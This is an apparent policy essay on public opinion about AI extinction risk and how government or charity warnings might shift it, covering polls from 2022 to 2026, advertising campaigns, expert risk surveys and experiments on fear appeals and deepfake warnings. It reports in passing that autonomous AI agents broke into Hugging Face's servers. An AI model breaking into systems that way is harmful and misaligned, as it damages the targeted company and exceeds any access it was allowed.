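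Psychologists have argued that graded terror alerts confuse people, that this confusion can lead them to underestimate the danger, and that officials should keep alerts simple and tell people what to do. For warnings about loss of control of AI, telling people what to do is much harder than keeping the message simple.

### How long the effects last

Carpenter and Pechmann note that the effects of adverts tend to appear within weeks or months and then fade. Few evaluations can show how quickly they fade, because most stop surveying people when the campaign ends. For example, Neff, Patel and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the National Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, surveyed 4,248 smokers again about four months after the first survey, just after the adverts ended.

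The Tips research gives some idea of how much of a campaign's effect fades. McAfee and colleagues estimated that the 2012 campaign led 1.64 million more people to try to quit smoking, and that 220,000 of them were still not smoking at the follow-up. Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues later estimated a similar number of extra attempts for that year, 1.70 million, but found that only about 104,000 people stayed off cigarettes for at least a year. On those figures, more than half of the people who had quit at the follow-up were smoking again within a year. Because nicotine is addictive and opinions about AI are not, this is only a loose guide to how fast concern about AI would fade.

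For AI, there is little evidence on lasting effects, and Barten's finding that about half of the new awareness lasts comes from small surveys. Interviewing participants in one of the larger randomised experiments again a month or more later would be much more informative and would cost little compared with a national campaign.

If a campaign's effect fades steadily, there is a limit to how much it can change opinion, however long it runs. Suppose, as an invented example, that each month of adverts makes another 1% of adults worried about AI, and half of the total gained so far wears off by the next month. The gain rises from 1 percentage point to 1.5 and then 1.75, but never exceeds 2. If the government stops the adverts when the gain is close to 2 points, the gain falls to about 1 point after a month and 0.25 after three.

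Governments sometimes stop funding campaigns that appear to work. In 1998, Florida launched "truth", an anti-smoking campaign for teenagers, with a budget of $78 million. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* describes its advertising as particularly effective at reducing tobacco use among the state's young people. The legislature still cut the budget to $38.7 million, then to $7.1 million, and by 2003 to $1 million, which more or less ended the campaign.

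A campaign's gains are most likely to last after its funding ends if they don't depend on people remembering the advert. For example, a family that has agreed on a secret word for emergencies still has it a year later. Concern about losing control of AI doesn't give households a similar measure to adopt, so a campaign about it would have to keep running, or lead to a law while people were still worried, to have a lasting effect.

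## What has moved public opinion since 2022

Americans worry more about AI than they did in 2022, although their government has run no national campaign about its dangers. Since then, companies have released powerful chatbots, experts have signed warnings, charities have bought adverts, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's servers. Repeated polls directly measure changes in opinion but give only weak evidence of their causes.

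### Who names AI without a prompt

Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The question does not mention AI, so it cannot prompt anyone to name it. The Observatory counts people as aware of AI risk if they write AI or a close term such as "robots" or "computers", but not if they write "technology". The last two columns of the table assume 300 people in each survey.

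| Survey | Named AI | Change in points | Change in standard errors | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | 2.1 | 1.25 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | 1.1 | 0.25 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | 2.8 | 0.45 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | 2.7 | 1.25 |

The latest rise in awareness, from 24% to 34%, has a standard error of √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300) = 0.037, or 3.7 points, so the 10-point rise is about 2.7 standard errors. If awareness had stayed the same, a gap this large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

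That calculation assumes a random sample of Americans, but the 300 people are paid Prolific users, who may have seen more questions about AI than other Americans have. Some of the rise could also come from a change in who uses Prolific. The Observatory admits that its method is rough, that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other. It says the 34% means little by itself. The trend is more reliable than any single result, because careless answers probably make up a similar share of every survey.

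The Observatory also says the curve is steepening, but this is less certain. The gap between the last two monthly rates is only about 1.4 standard errors, partly because both rates depend on the December 2025 survey. If the true figure that month was 27%, the two rates would be 0.6 and 0.9 points, and most of the acceleration would disappear.

People can also put AI third on their list while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. Otto Barten concluded from the December 2025 survey that majority support for regulation aimed specifically at extinction, rather than job losses, was still unlikely.

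### Concern jumped early and then levelled off

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polls on AI are rare. One of the few American series is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who said yes was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

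The overall share has stayed flat since then, but younger and older adults have moved in opposite directions. Between 2023 and 2026 the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Fear for jobs may explain the rise among the young. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% between 2024 and 2026, the largest increase of any age group. People aged 50 to 64 may have grown used to the technology, though they too became slightly more likely to expect job losses.

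The apparent trend in opinion can depend on the starting year. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A charity that started campaigning in 2025 could claim an 8-point rise, although the share had only returned to about its 2023 level.

Workers have also become more worried about their own jobs. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. YouGov (2026) asked a different question, whether AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, and 63% said yes in February 2026, about the same as in September 2025. The increase in workers' worries about their own jobs may therefore have come mostly after February.

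Many of the most striking recent poll figures have no earlier figure to compare with. Quinnipiac University reported on 30 September 2026 that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The 40-point gap probably comes mostly from the wording, since people can be somewhat concerned about a threat without considering the risk high. Presenting the two figures as a trend could make concern appear to have collapsed in a month.

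Fears can look new when a survey first includes questions about them. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears first included questions about two AI fears in 2026. The Bangladeshi magazine Kishor Alo reports that both entered the top ten that year, with about 52% of respondents afraid that AI would harm politics.

Figures on the pace of AI development are a little easier to compare. In January 2026, 59% of voters told Fox News that AI was moving too fast, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late September, 64% of adults said the same in a poll of 2,140 people by AP-NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives that poll's margin of error as 2.9 points. The two pollsters used different samples and probably different wording, so the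 5-point rise is at most weak evidence that opinion changed.

There is less evidence from outside the United States. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings in September 2026. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has published figures on British adults' awareness of AI and their views of its benefits and risks, which would give a future British campaign a baseline.

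An opinion column in the Saudi newspaper Okaz cites a 2026 poll in which 85% of respondents in China, 80% in India and 50% in Japan thought AI products brought more benefits than harms, compared with 38% in the United States. The column does not name the pollster, so the exact figures may be unreliable. It suggests that people in rich countries see AI as competing with their expertise, while people in poorer countries see it as giving them expertise they could never get before. If so, news of the same AI incident might alarm Americans much more than Indians, and an American study would be a poor guide to the effects of an Indian campaign.

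### Few people call AI a top issue

Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In *Most Important Problem*, no more than 1% named the advancement of computers and technology in any month from March to September 2026. Gallup doesn't list AI separately, and people worried about automation might have answered "jobs" instead. But adding everyone who named unemployment would bring the total to only about 3% in any of those months. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership.

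An event can change these answers quickly. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem a month after the attacks of September 2001, and less than 1% did in August 2026. The share naming AI could also rise a lot, but the decline for terrorism suggests that such a rise would eventually fade.

Voters can worry about AI without treating it as a top issue. The clearest evidence is a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, which Jain (2026) describes in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, published in the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, only about 2% did both.

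That is 2 in 27, or 7%, of the voters who expected extinction, compared with about 4 in 73, or 5%, of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares rough, but people who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity seem to have been hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical until people see it in their own lives. Some respondents may also have said "likely" without thinking much about it.

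The summer's incidents and the September warnings did not make AI voters' top priority either. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found in late October that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest.

AI became an issue in some midterm campaigns, partly through concerns about electricity and land. Less than two weeks before the vote, it was a major theme in several races, including close ones in Ohio, and some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the White House's support for data centres (iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, "Two thirds of Americans reject new data centres"). In an earlier poll described by RealClearPolling, 29% of respondents were most concerned about higher electricity bills and 21% about job losses. People can therefore vote against a candidate over AI without thinking about the risk of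 losing control of it.

### What happened just before opinion moved

The table sets the main events beside the polls taken before and after them.

| Event | What pollsters measured | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | More concerned than excited, 2022 to 2023 | 38% to 52% |
| | Named AI unprompted, December 2022 to April 2023 | 7% to 12% |
| Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 | More concerned than excited, 2023 to 2024 | 52% to 51% |
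| | Named AI unprompted, April 2023 to April 2024 | 12% to 15% |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Named AI unprompted, December 2025 to August 2026 | 24% to 34% |
| | AI does more harm than good in daily life, March to September 2026 | Little change |
| White House reassurance, September 2026 | Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI, September and October 2026 (two pollsters) | 67% and 67% |

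The most obvious explanation for the jump in concern in 2023 is ChatGPT, which let millions of people try a capable chatbot for themselves. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the open letter calling for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction, which came out in the same months. Warnings about extinction probably weren't the main cause, since unprompted awareness of that danger was still only 15% in April 2024. Warnings about jobs, cheating or misinformation may have mattered more.

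The Bletchley Park summit was the most prominent government event on AI risk of the period, but it had no visible effect on American opinion. Pew recorded the jump in concern in summer 2023, before the summit, and the 2024 figure was a point lower. Awareness of extinction risk rose by 3 points in the year that included the summit, which could be due to chance. These polls are a weak test, however, because the British government hosted the summit for officials and companies, not the American public. British polls that used the same wording before and after the summit would be much more useful.

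The effect of the Hugging Face break-in on public opinion is harder to judge. The unprompted awareness figure rose by 10 points over a period that included the break-in, but the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found concern rising quickly in a September poll.

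One way to reconcile them is that people learned of a danger to society without expecting it to harm them personally. An agent hacking a software company, for example, doesn't stop someone from using AI to write a shopping list. In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them. Two months after autonomous agents had caused harm, Quinnipiac also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents.

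Many people may have missed the break-in. Most participants in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of it, while 69% of Americans in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. The focus groups were small, but the calls may have reached more people than the break-in that helped prompt them.

Official reassurances about AI are the closest thing to a test of whether government messages change public opinion. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and at the end of September he announced that technology leaders had agreed to police themselves. AP-NORC finished a poll the day before he met them, and ABC News and The Washington Post published another in October. Both found that 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI. Different organisations ran the polls, so a small change could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign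 that the announcement calmed many people.

Reassurance may have worked on his own supporters. In June 2025 Pew found Republicans and Democrats equally concerned about AI in daily life. In autumn 2026 three other polls found a clear gap:

- 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly.
- 29% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats told YouGov that the risks were very serious.
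- 47% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats told ABC News and The Washington Post that AI was bad for society.

Republicans may have followed Trump's lead, or Democrats may have grown more worried because they distrust the administration overseeing AI. The questions also differed from Pew's, and asking whether AI is developing too fast comes close to asking whether Trump is right. If Pew published its 2026 figures by party, readers could check whether the partisan gap had opened.

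### Why the dates can't settle the cause

There are only four changes to explain between the Observatory's five surveys. The candidate causes include at least two famous open letters, a summit, several generations of chatbots, lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, rising worry about jobs, charity adverts and the break-in. With so few surveys, almost any of these could seem to explain the changes. Pew's surveys have the same problem because they are a year apart, and dozens of things happen in between.

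Public concern can also lead to campaigns, because charities raise money more easily when people are already anxious and ministers give speeches on subjects that voters have started to ask about. In *Protect what's human*, a report on an $8 million advertising campaign in February 2026, Combs noted that polls already showed rising anxiety about AI. A researcher who saw adverts and worry increase together might credit the adverts with a trend that had encouraged someone to buy them.

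A delayed effect would be even harder to detect. Someone who dismissed the 2023 statement on extinction when she read it might have taken it seriously three years later, when news of the break-in reminded her of it. Both the statement and the break-in would then have caused her change of mind, and there would be no simple way to say which mattered more.

Researchers could better measure the effect of news by using polls that happened to be in progress when it broke. Suppose a pollster interviews 2,000 people over six days, and a company discloses a serious incident on the evening of the third. About 1,000 people answer before the news and 1,000 after. The difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of the news only if the groups are otherwise alike, which the pollster can partly check by comparing their ages, education and party. This method also measures a reaction over a few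 days, so it wouldn't show whether the worry lasted.

Nobody seems to have published such a study of the break-in or the September warnings. Asking the same question about AI every week would have been almost as useful. The Economist and YouGov already poll about 1,500 Americans each week, enough to reliably distinguish a jump of more than about 4 points from chance. Including the question in that poll would have shown whether opinion moved in the week of the break-in, in the week of the warnings, or gradually throughout.

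An even better test would compare places that saw more of a charity's adverts with places that saw fewer, as researchers did for the American anti-smoking adverts. None of the recent charity campaigns on AI appears to have published such a study.

### What charities have tried

The $8 million campaign that Combs describes is the Future of Life Institute's "Protect What's Human". Its 60-second adverts barely mention catastrophe. One asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines cannot raise children. Another praises the hands that built America and ends with a call to regulate AI. Megan Garcia, who sued two technology companies after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign.

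The institute evidently concluded, like Trippenbach and colleagues, that messages about children and jobs engage the public better than messages about extinction. The adverts are therefore unlikely to have caused the rise in the Observatory's figures, since a parent worried about a chatbot companion has no particular reason to list AI as something that could end humanity. The adverts could have affected views on regulation, but the institute doesn't seem to have published any measure of that.

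The $8 million budget was also small by the standards of official campaigns. Congress gave the anti-drug campaign more than $1.2 billion over about seven years, enough to spend $8 million every two to three weeks. The $8 million came to about three cents for each of some 270 million American adults. Any effect on national opinion would probably be too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety supported a campaign called Team Human, in which online video makers asked their followers to sign a call for a global slowdown in AI development through international agreements. The Center says the creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them. Its announcement does not include the number of views or signatures.

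Combined subscriber counts are a poor measure of reach. Suppose, for illustration, that the 300 million subscriptions belong to 150 million people, because many follow several channels. If a fifth of them watch the video and a third of those viewers live in the United States, 10 million Americans see it, or nearly 4% of adults. If it persuades 5% of them, national opinion moves by about 0.2 percentage points. A video maker does have an advantage over a minister, because her viewers chose to follow her and may already trust her.

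The Center also ran a songwriting contest with $25,000 in prizes and co-hosted a retreat for actors, creators and media executives. The winning song was about what people lose when machines take over making art, and the runner-up was about handing more and more of one's life to AI. Only the third-place song was about losing control of a machine. The writers chose their own subjects, so this is a small sign that people think of everyday losses more readily than extinction.

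The Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed extinction directly in a film it launched in November 2026, made with the agency Don't Panic, about a public that never agreed to the risks of superintelligence. It planned to show the film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. The most detailed criticism comes from *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), by a user of the forum LessWrong who wants such campaigns to succeed. The film never defines superintelligence, and rcc thinks some viewers will confuse it with Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" as a new name for AI, in which case the White House's wording would change how they understand the charity's warning.

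According to rcc, the film also makes people feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then urges them to oppose superintelligence without explaining how it could cause extinction. As a fear appeal, the film makes the threat seem severe but gives viewers little reason to think it likely, so many may ignore it.

Other users disagreed. One replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know about killer machines from films, so an emotional appeal can come first and the arguments later. Another thought almost any advertising was better than none, because people take a lack of adverts as a sign that few care. All of them were guessing about viewers very unlike themselves. The institute could test the film's effect by showing it to one randomly chosen group and an unrelated film to another.

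The New York adverts would also allow a test outside the laboratory. Researchers could ask people in New York and a similar city the Observatory's unprompted question before the adverts appear and a few weeks afterwards. To detect a gain in New York 5 points above the change in the other city, they would need about 2,800 people per city in each round, or about 11,000 interviews in all.

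## Do warnings overstate or distort the danger?

Nate Soares, whose institute made the film about superintelligence, says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he thinks everyone on the planet dying is "the most likely outcome". His institute is a charity and can advertise its president's opinion, but a government that promoted it would be taking sides in a dispute among experts, most of whom think extinction is much less likely than he does.

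A warning can mislead by claiming more than the evidence supports. It can also draw attention away from other harms, frighten people without leading them to act, or make them doubt things that are true. Experiments with messages about AI provide direct evidence on how wording affects the last three problems, but none of those messages came from a government.

### What AI researchers think the chance is

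Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI in line with human intentions. In September 2026, the week Jacob Coxon resigned from the company, Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

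AI researchers as a group give lower figures. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which Kestin and Soares used as a comparison, the median of the 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The question had no deadline and covered both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Hubinger's figure is more than twice the median, although it covers a narrower outcome and a shorter period.

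The mean is much higher than the median because a few people gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 16.3%, close to the real figures. It would be truthful for a campaigner to say that researchers put the chance at 16% on average, and for a sceptic to say that most of them put it at 5% or less. The real answers ran from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

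Critics doubt that the survey question measures anything useful. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that its wording promotes the idea of an existential threat. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object that asking experts for a probability hides how uncertain and divided they are, and note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust her method is because they misunderstand it. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is some evidence that the respondents were representative but doesn't settle the complaint about wording.

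In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 researchers who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. An open question asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse at 10%, misinformation at 9% and jobs at 7%. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI under human control or in line with human values. Karanam's account of researchers who do not see extinction as a major concern is based on this survey.

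The two surveys conflict less than they seem. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of mass disinformation could reasonably name disinformation as her main worry, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to how many researchers think extinction is possible. But a leaflet that cited "experts" and opened with extinction would misrepresent most researchers' main worry.

Only 7.6% of the people invited to take the London survey responded, and they answered two years before the incidents of 2026. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Their reasons may have little to do with extinction, but it would be a mistake to cite the 2024 answers as if nothing had changed.

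Researchers are also more optimistic about AI than the public. In the 2024 survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in 2023. A campaign that brought public opinion into line with the researchers' would, on that measure, make people less worried. But researchers' careers depend on AI, and O'Donovan and colleagues themselves advise scepticism towards people with a financial stake in the technology they are assessing.

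Choosing better experts wouldn't remove the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, put it at 0.12%, more than 160 times lower. A government that picked one figure would be deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more.

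If a government gives no figure, people may get one from a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* posed the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers, and their estimate of 10% is twice the researchers' median. The paper warns that these answers probably echo the models' training data, including published polls of experts. People could therefore mistake a chatbot's answer for an independent opinion when it partly repeats the experts' estimates.

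### Putting the risk into one sentence

Estimates also change as people repeat them. Hubinger gave a personal estimate for "the next decade". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) credited the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", shortening it from ten years to about four. The article itself had both details right. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that Anthropic has not adopted the figure and that Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low.

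If an official had to write one sentence about extinction for a leaflet, using only the 2023 survey and Hubinger's remarks, any of the three sentences in the table would be defensible.

| Sentence in the leaflet | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Scientists warn that AI could wipe out humanity." | Half of the researchers surveyed put the chance at 5% or less |
| "Experts say the risk from today's AI is low." | The warnings concern future AI, and half of the researchers put that chance at 5% or more |
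| "Half of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity at 5% or less, but some put it far higher." | Nobody has a tested way to calculate the chance |

The "Scientists warn" version overstates the danger by implying that scientists agree. The reassuring version understates it, although Hubinger himself would accept the wording. The long version is the fairest, but at 29 words, compared with 8 for the alarming one, it is too long for a bus shelter poster, and few people use the word "disempower". Posters and short adverts suit dangers that need no qualification, such as voice cloning, while extinction is better covered in formats with room to explain the disagreement.

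Even a fair statement of the 5% figure can mislead by making the risk sound small. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing, and a small chance of harm deserves attention when the harm is large enough. *Big bang, low bar* argues along these lines against the editors of Nature, who had urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The plane comparison has limits, though, because an airline would calculate its figure from records of real flights, while the 5% summarises guesses about something that has never happened.

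*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee also said, without giving a numerical estimate, that catastrophic risks were less likely than near-term ones but could not be ruled out, and it noted the lack of early-warning indicators. A leaflet could use the statement about likelihood almost unchanged.

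A fair message may calm some readers, as the experts' 5% estimate seemed to do in the AI Impacts poll, so a minister who wants support for a law may be tempted to leave the estimate out. The minister would then be relying on readers to believe the risk is higher than most experts think.

Some critics object to any claim about extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubted one proposed mechanism, a virus designed by AI. He said that assembling one requires the right parts, order and temperature, and would more likely fail than succeed.

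An official message can partly answer Khlaaf by describing real incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, and using forecasts that people can check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers defined events, including smaller harms and a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how severe each kind of harm might be over five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Any ranking of the results would still involve value judgements, because someone has to decide how many deaths are as bad as widespread voter suppression.

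### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harms

Critics quoted by Scientific American say that preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from discussing, researching and regulating problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy. This distraction hypothesis combines several claims, because individuals, research funders and legislators could each lose focus without the others doing so. Most of the experimental evidence is about individuals.

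*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that University of Zurich researchers ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see five news headlines with opening lines about AI catastrophe, five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups differed in subject but not in writing style.

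Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on a scale from 1 to 5, about 6% or 7% of the scale. Even so, participants rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to.

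The headlines did not reduce the first of those ratings for present harms, and in February they raised it by 0.18 points. Reading that AI might escape human control may make it easier to believe that AI also spreads false information.

One result did fit the distraction hypothesis. In the May study, people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 10, than people who saw none. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so they applied a stricter standard. The May result just missed it, with a P value of 0.051.

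In June, with 4,800 participants, the same rating was 0.11 points higher among people who saw the catastrophe headlines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported P value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, and a fall as large as May's is unlikely.

The May and June results differ by more than chance would usually produce. In May, half of the participants were British and everyone rated one harm of each kind, whereas the June participants were all American and rated every harm. A government planning a British campaign has some reason to repeat the test in Britain. Still, the three studies together are fairly good evidence that a few headlines about catastrophe don't make people dismiss fraud or bias.

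The participants saw the headlines once and answered questions straight away, so the results can't show what months of coverage would do. People might tire of the subject or become more frightened with each story. A bigger problem is that a participant can give both kinds of harm a 9, but a newspaper has limited space, so more stories about one can mean fewer about the other. Suppose a paper runs ten stories about AI a month, eight of them on fraud, bias and jobs. If an official campaign about extinction leads its editor to run six stories on extinction and only four on those present harms, readers will see half as many stories about present harms, even though no single story made anyone care less about them.

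*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that the Zurich result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It discusses the result alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes likewise says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

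The claim that warnings distract institutions from present harms needs its own evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes one version, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and the hype distracts people from present harms. Both steps are open to question. ChatGPT may have caused both the talk and the investment, and extra investment need not stop anyone from tackling biased software. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could draw attention away from present harms.

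California is a small counterexample. In the week of the September warnings, its governor signed one bill on independent organisations that check AI systems and another on standards for AI auditors, according to the Los Angeles Times. He has also signed a bill against addictive features on platforms used by children. But legislators had written these bills before Coxon resigned, so they are weak evidence of how a sustained campaign would affect a legislature's timetable.

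Researchers could test the institutional claim by counting parliamentary questions, grants and news stories about fraud and bias before and after a campaign. Until then, a government could reduce the danger by protecting the budget of its existing fraud campaigns and mentioning present harms in the same leaflet. It should also avoid calling catastrophe the "real" danger of AI, since that may lead readers to ignore the other dangers.

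### What people do with their fear

Trippenbach and colleagues blame extinction warnings for failing to mobilise the public. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a survey experiment, part of a master's dissertation at Oxford, that tested whether the tone of such a warning matters. Of the 1,200 Americans surveyed, a comparison group read nothing, and three groups each read an article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article covered only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and a third moved from fear to hope.

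The frightening article raised people's sense of risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Among readers of the frightening article, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% in the comparison group, and the share who called it "extremely low" was a third of the comparison group's.

For regulation, the order was different. Support for a federal agency to regulate AI, similar to the one that approves medicines, was higher in all three groups than in the comparison group. It was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a smaller advantage for the hopeful article. An automatic summary posted beneath Johanna's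 results includes the claim that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation", without this caveat.

The hopeful article's advantage came at least partly from readers finding it more credible and thinking that regulation would work. Feeling hopeful does not seem to explain the advantage, since readers who felt hopeful were less likely to back a six-month pause in AI development, and fear was associated with more support for regulation. These results fit the research on fear appeals, which finds that frightening messages are more persuasive when people believe the proposed response will work.

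These results are some evidence against the idea that fear paralyses people. The frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a pause, and its readers were more likely than the comparison group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. The effects on those intentions were small, and nobody checked whether people followed through.

Johanna urges caution about the results because the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Otto Barten pointed out that only one article represented each tone, so something else about an article could explain its effect. Lightspeed Grants paid for the participants.

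An official warning about loss of control will probably win more support for a law if it explains how the law would reduce the danger, perhaps by comparing it with the approval of medicines. The government must also believe the explanation. Hubinger says that researchers don't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under control, so a leaflet full of promising solutions might raise support by understating the problem. Ministers could more easily defend a message about measures they have taken, such as a system for reporting AI incidents, once one exists.

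### Warnings that make people doubt real videos

Governments warn about deepfakes far more often than about extinction, and the best evidence of a warning backfiring is about deepfakes. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, showed 1,396 people a video of an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional treatment. Half saw the real recording and half a deepfake of it. Within each half, a randomly chosen group also saw a warning above the video that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said.

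Participants then rated how much they agreed that the video was fake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real recording, so it made people more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

Ternovski and colleagues showed 1,925 people a genuine clip from 2002 in which the Republican Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose. The share who thought the clip was fake rose from 24.2% without the warning to 34.6% with it. The warning also lowered by 14.1 percentage points the share who correctly said that Romney had once supported access to abortion.

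The harm this does depends on how many videos are fake. As a rough illustration, suppose a voter sees 100 political videos, 5 of which are deepfakes, and the experiments' figures apply to all of them. In the essential-oils experiment, the warning raised the share of people who recognised the deepfake as fake from 24.2% to 35.4%. A warning would then lead the voter, on average, to catch about half a deepfake more and wrongly suspect about ten more genuine videos.

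People already use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss real recordings. Ternovski and colleagues report that some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested his 2020 concession video was a deepfake. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the officer who made the arrest admitted relying on his "naked eye". A politician caught on camera could cite an official warning to cast doubt on real footage, without saying anything false.

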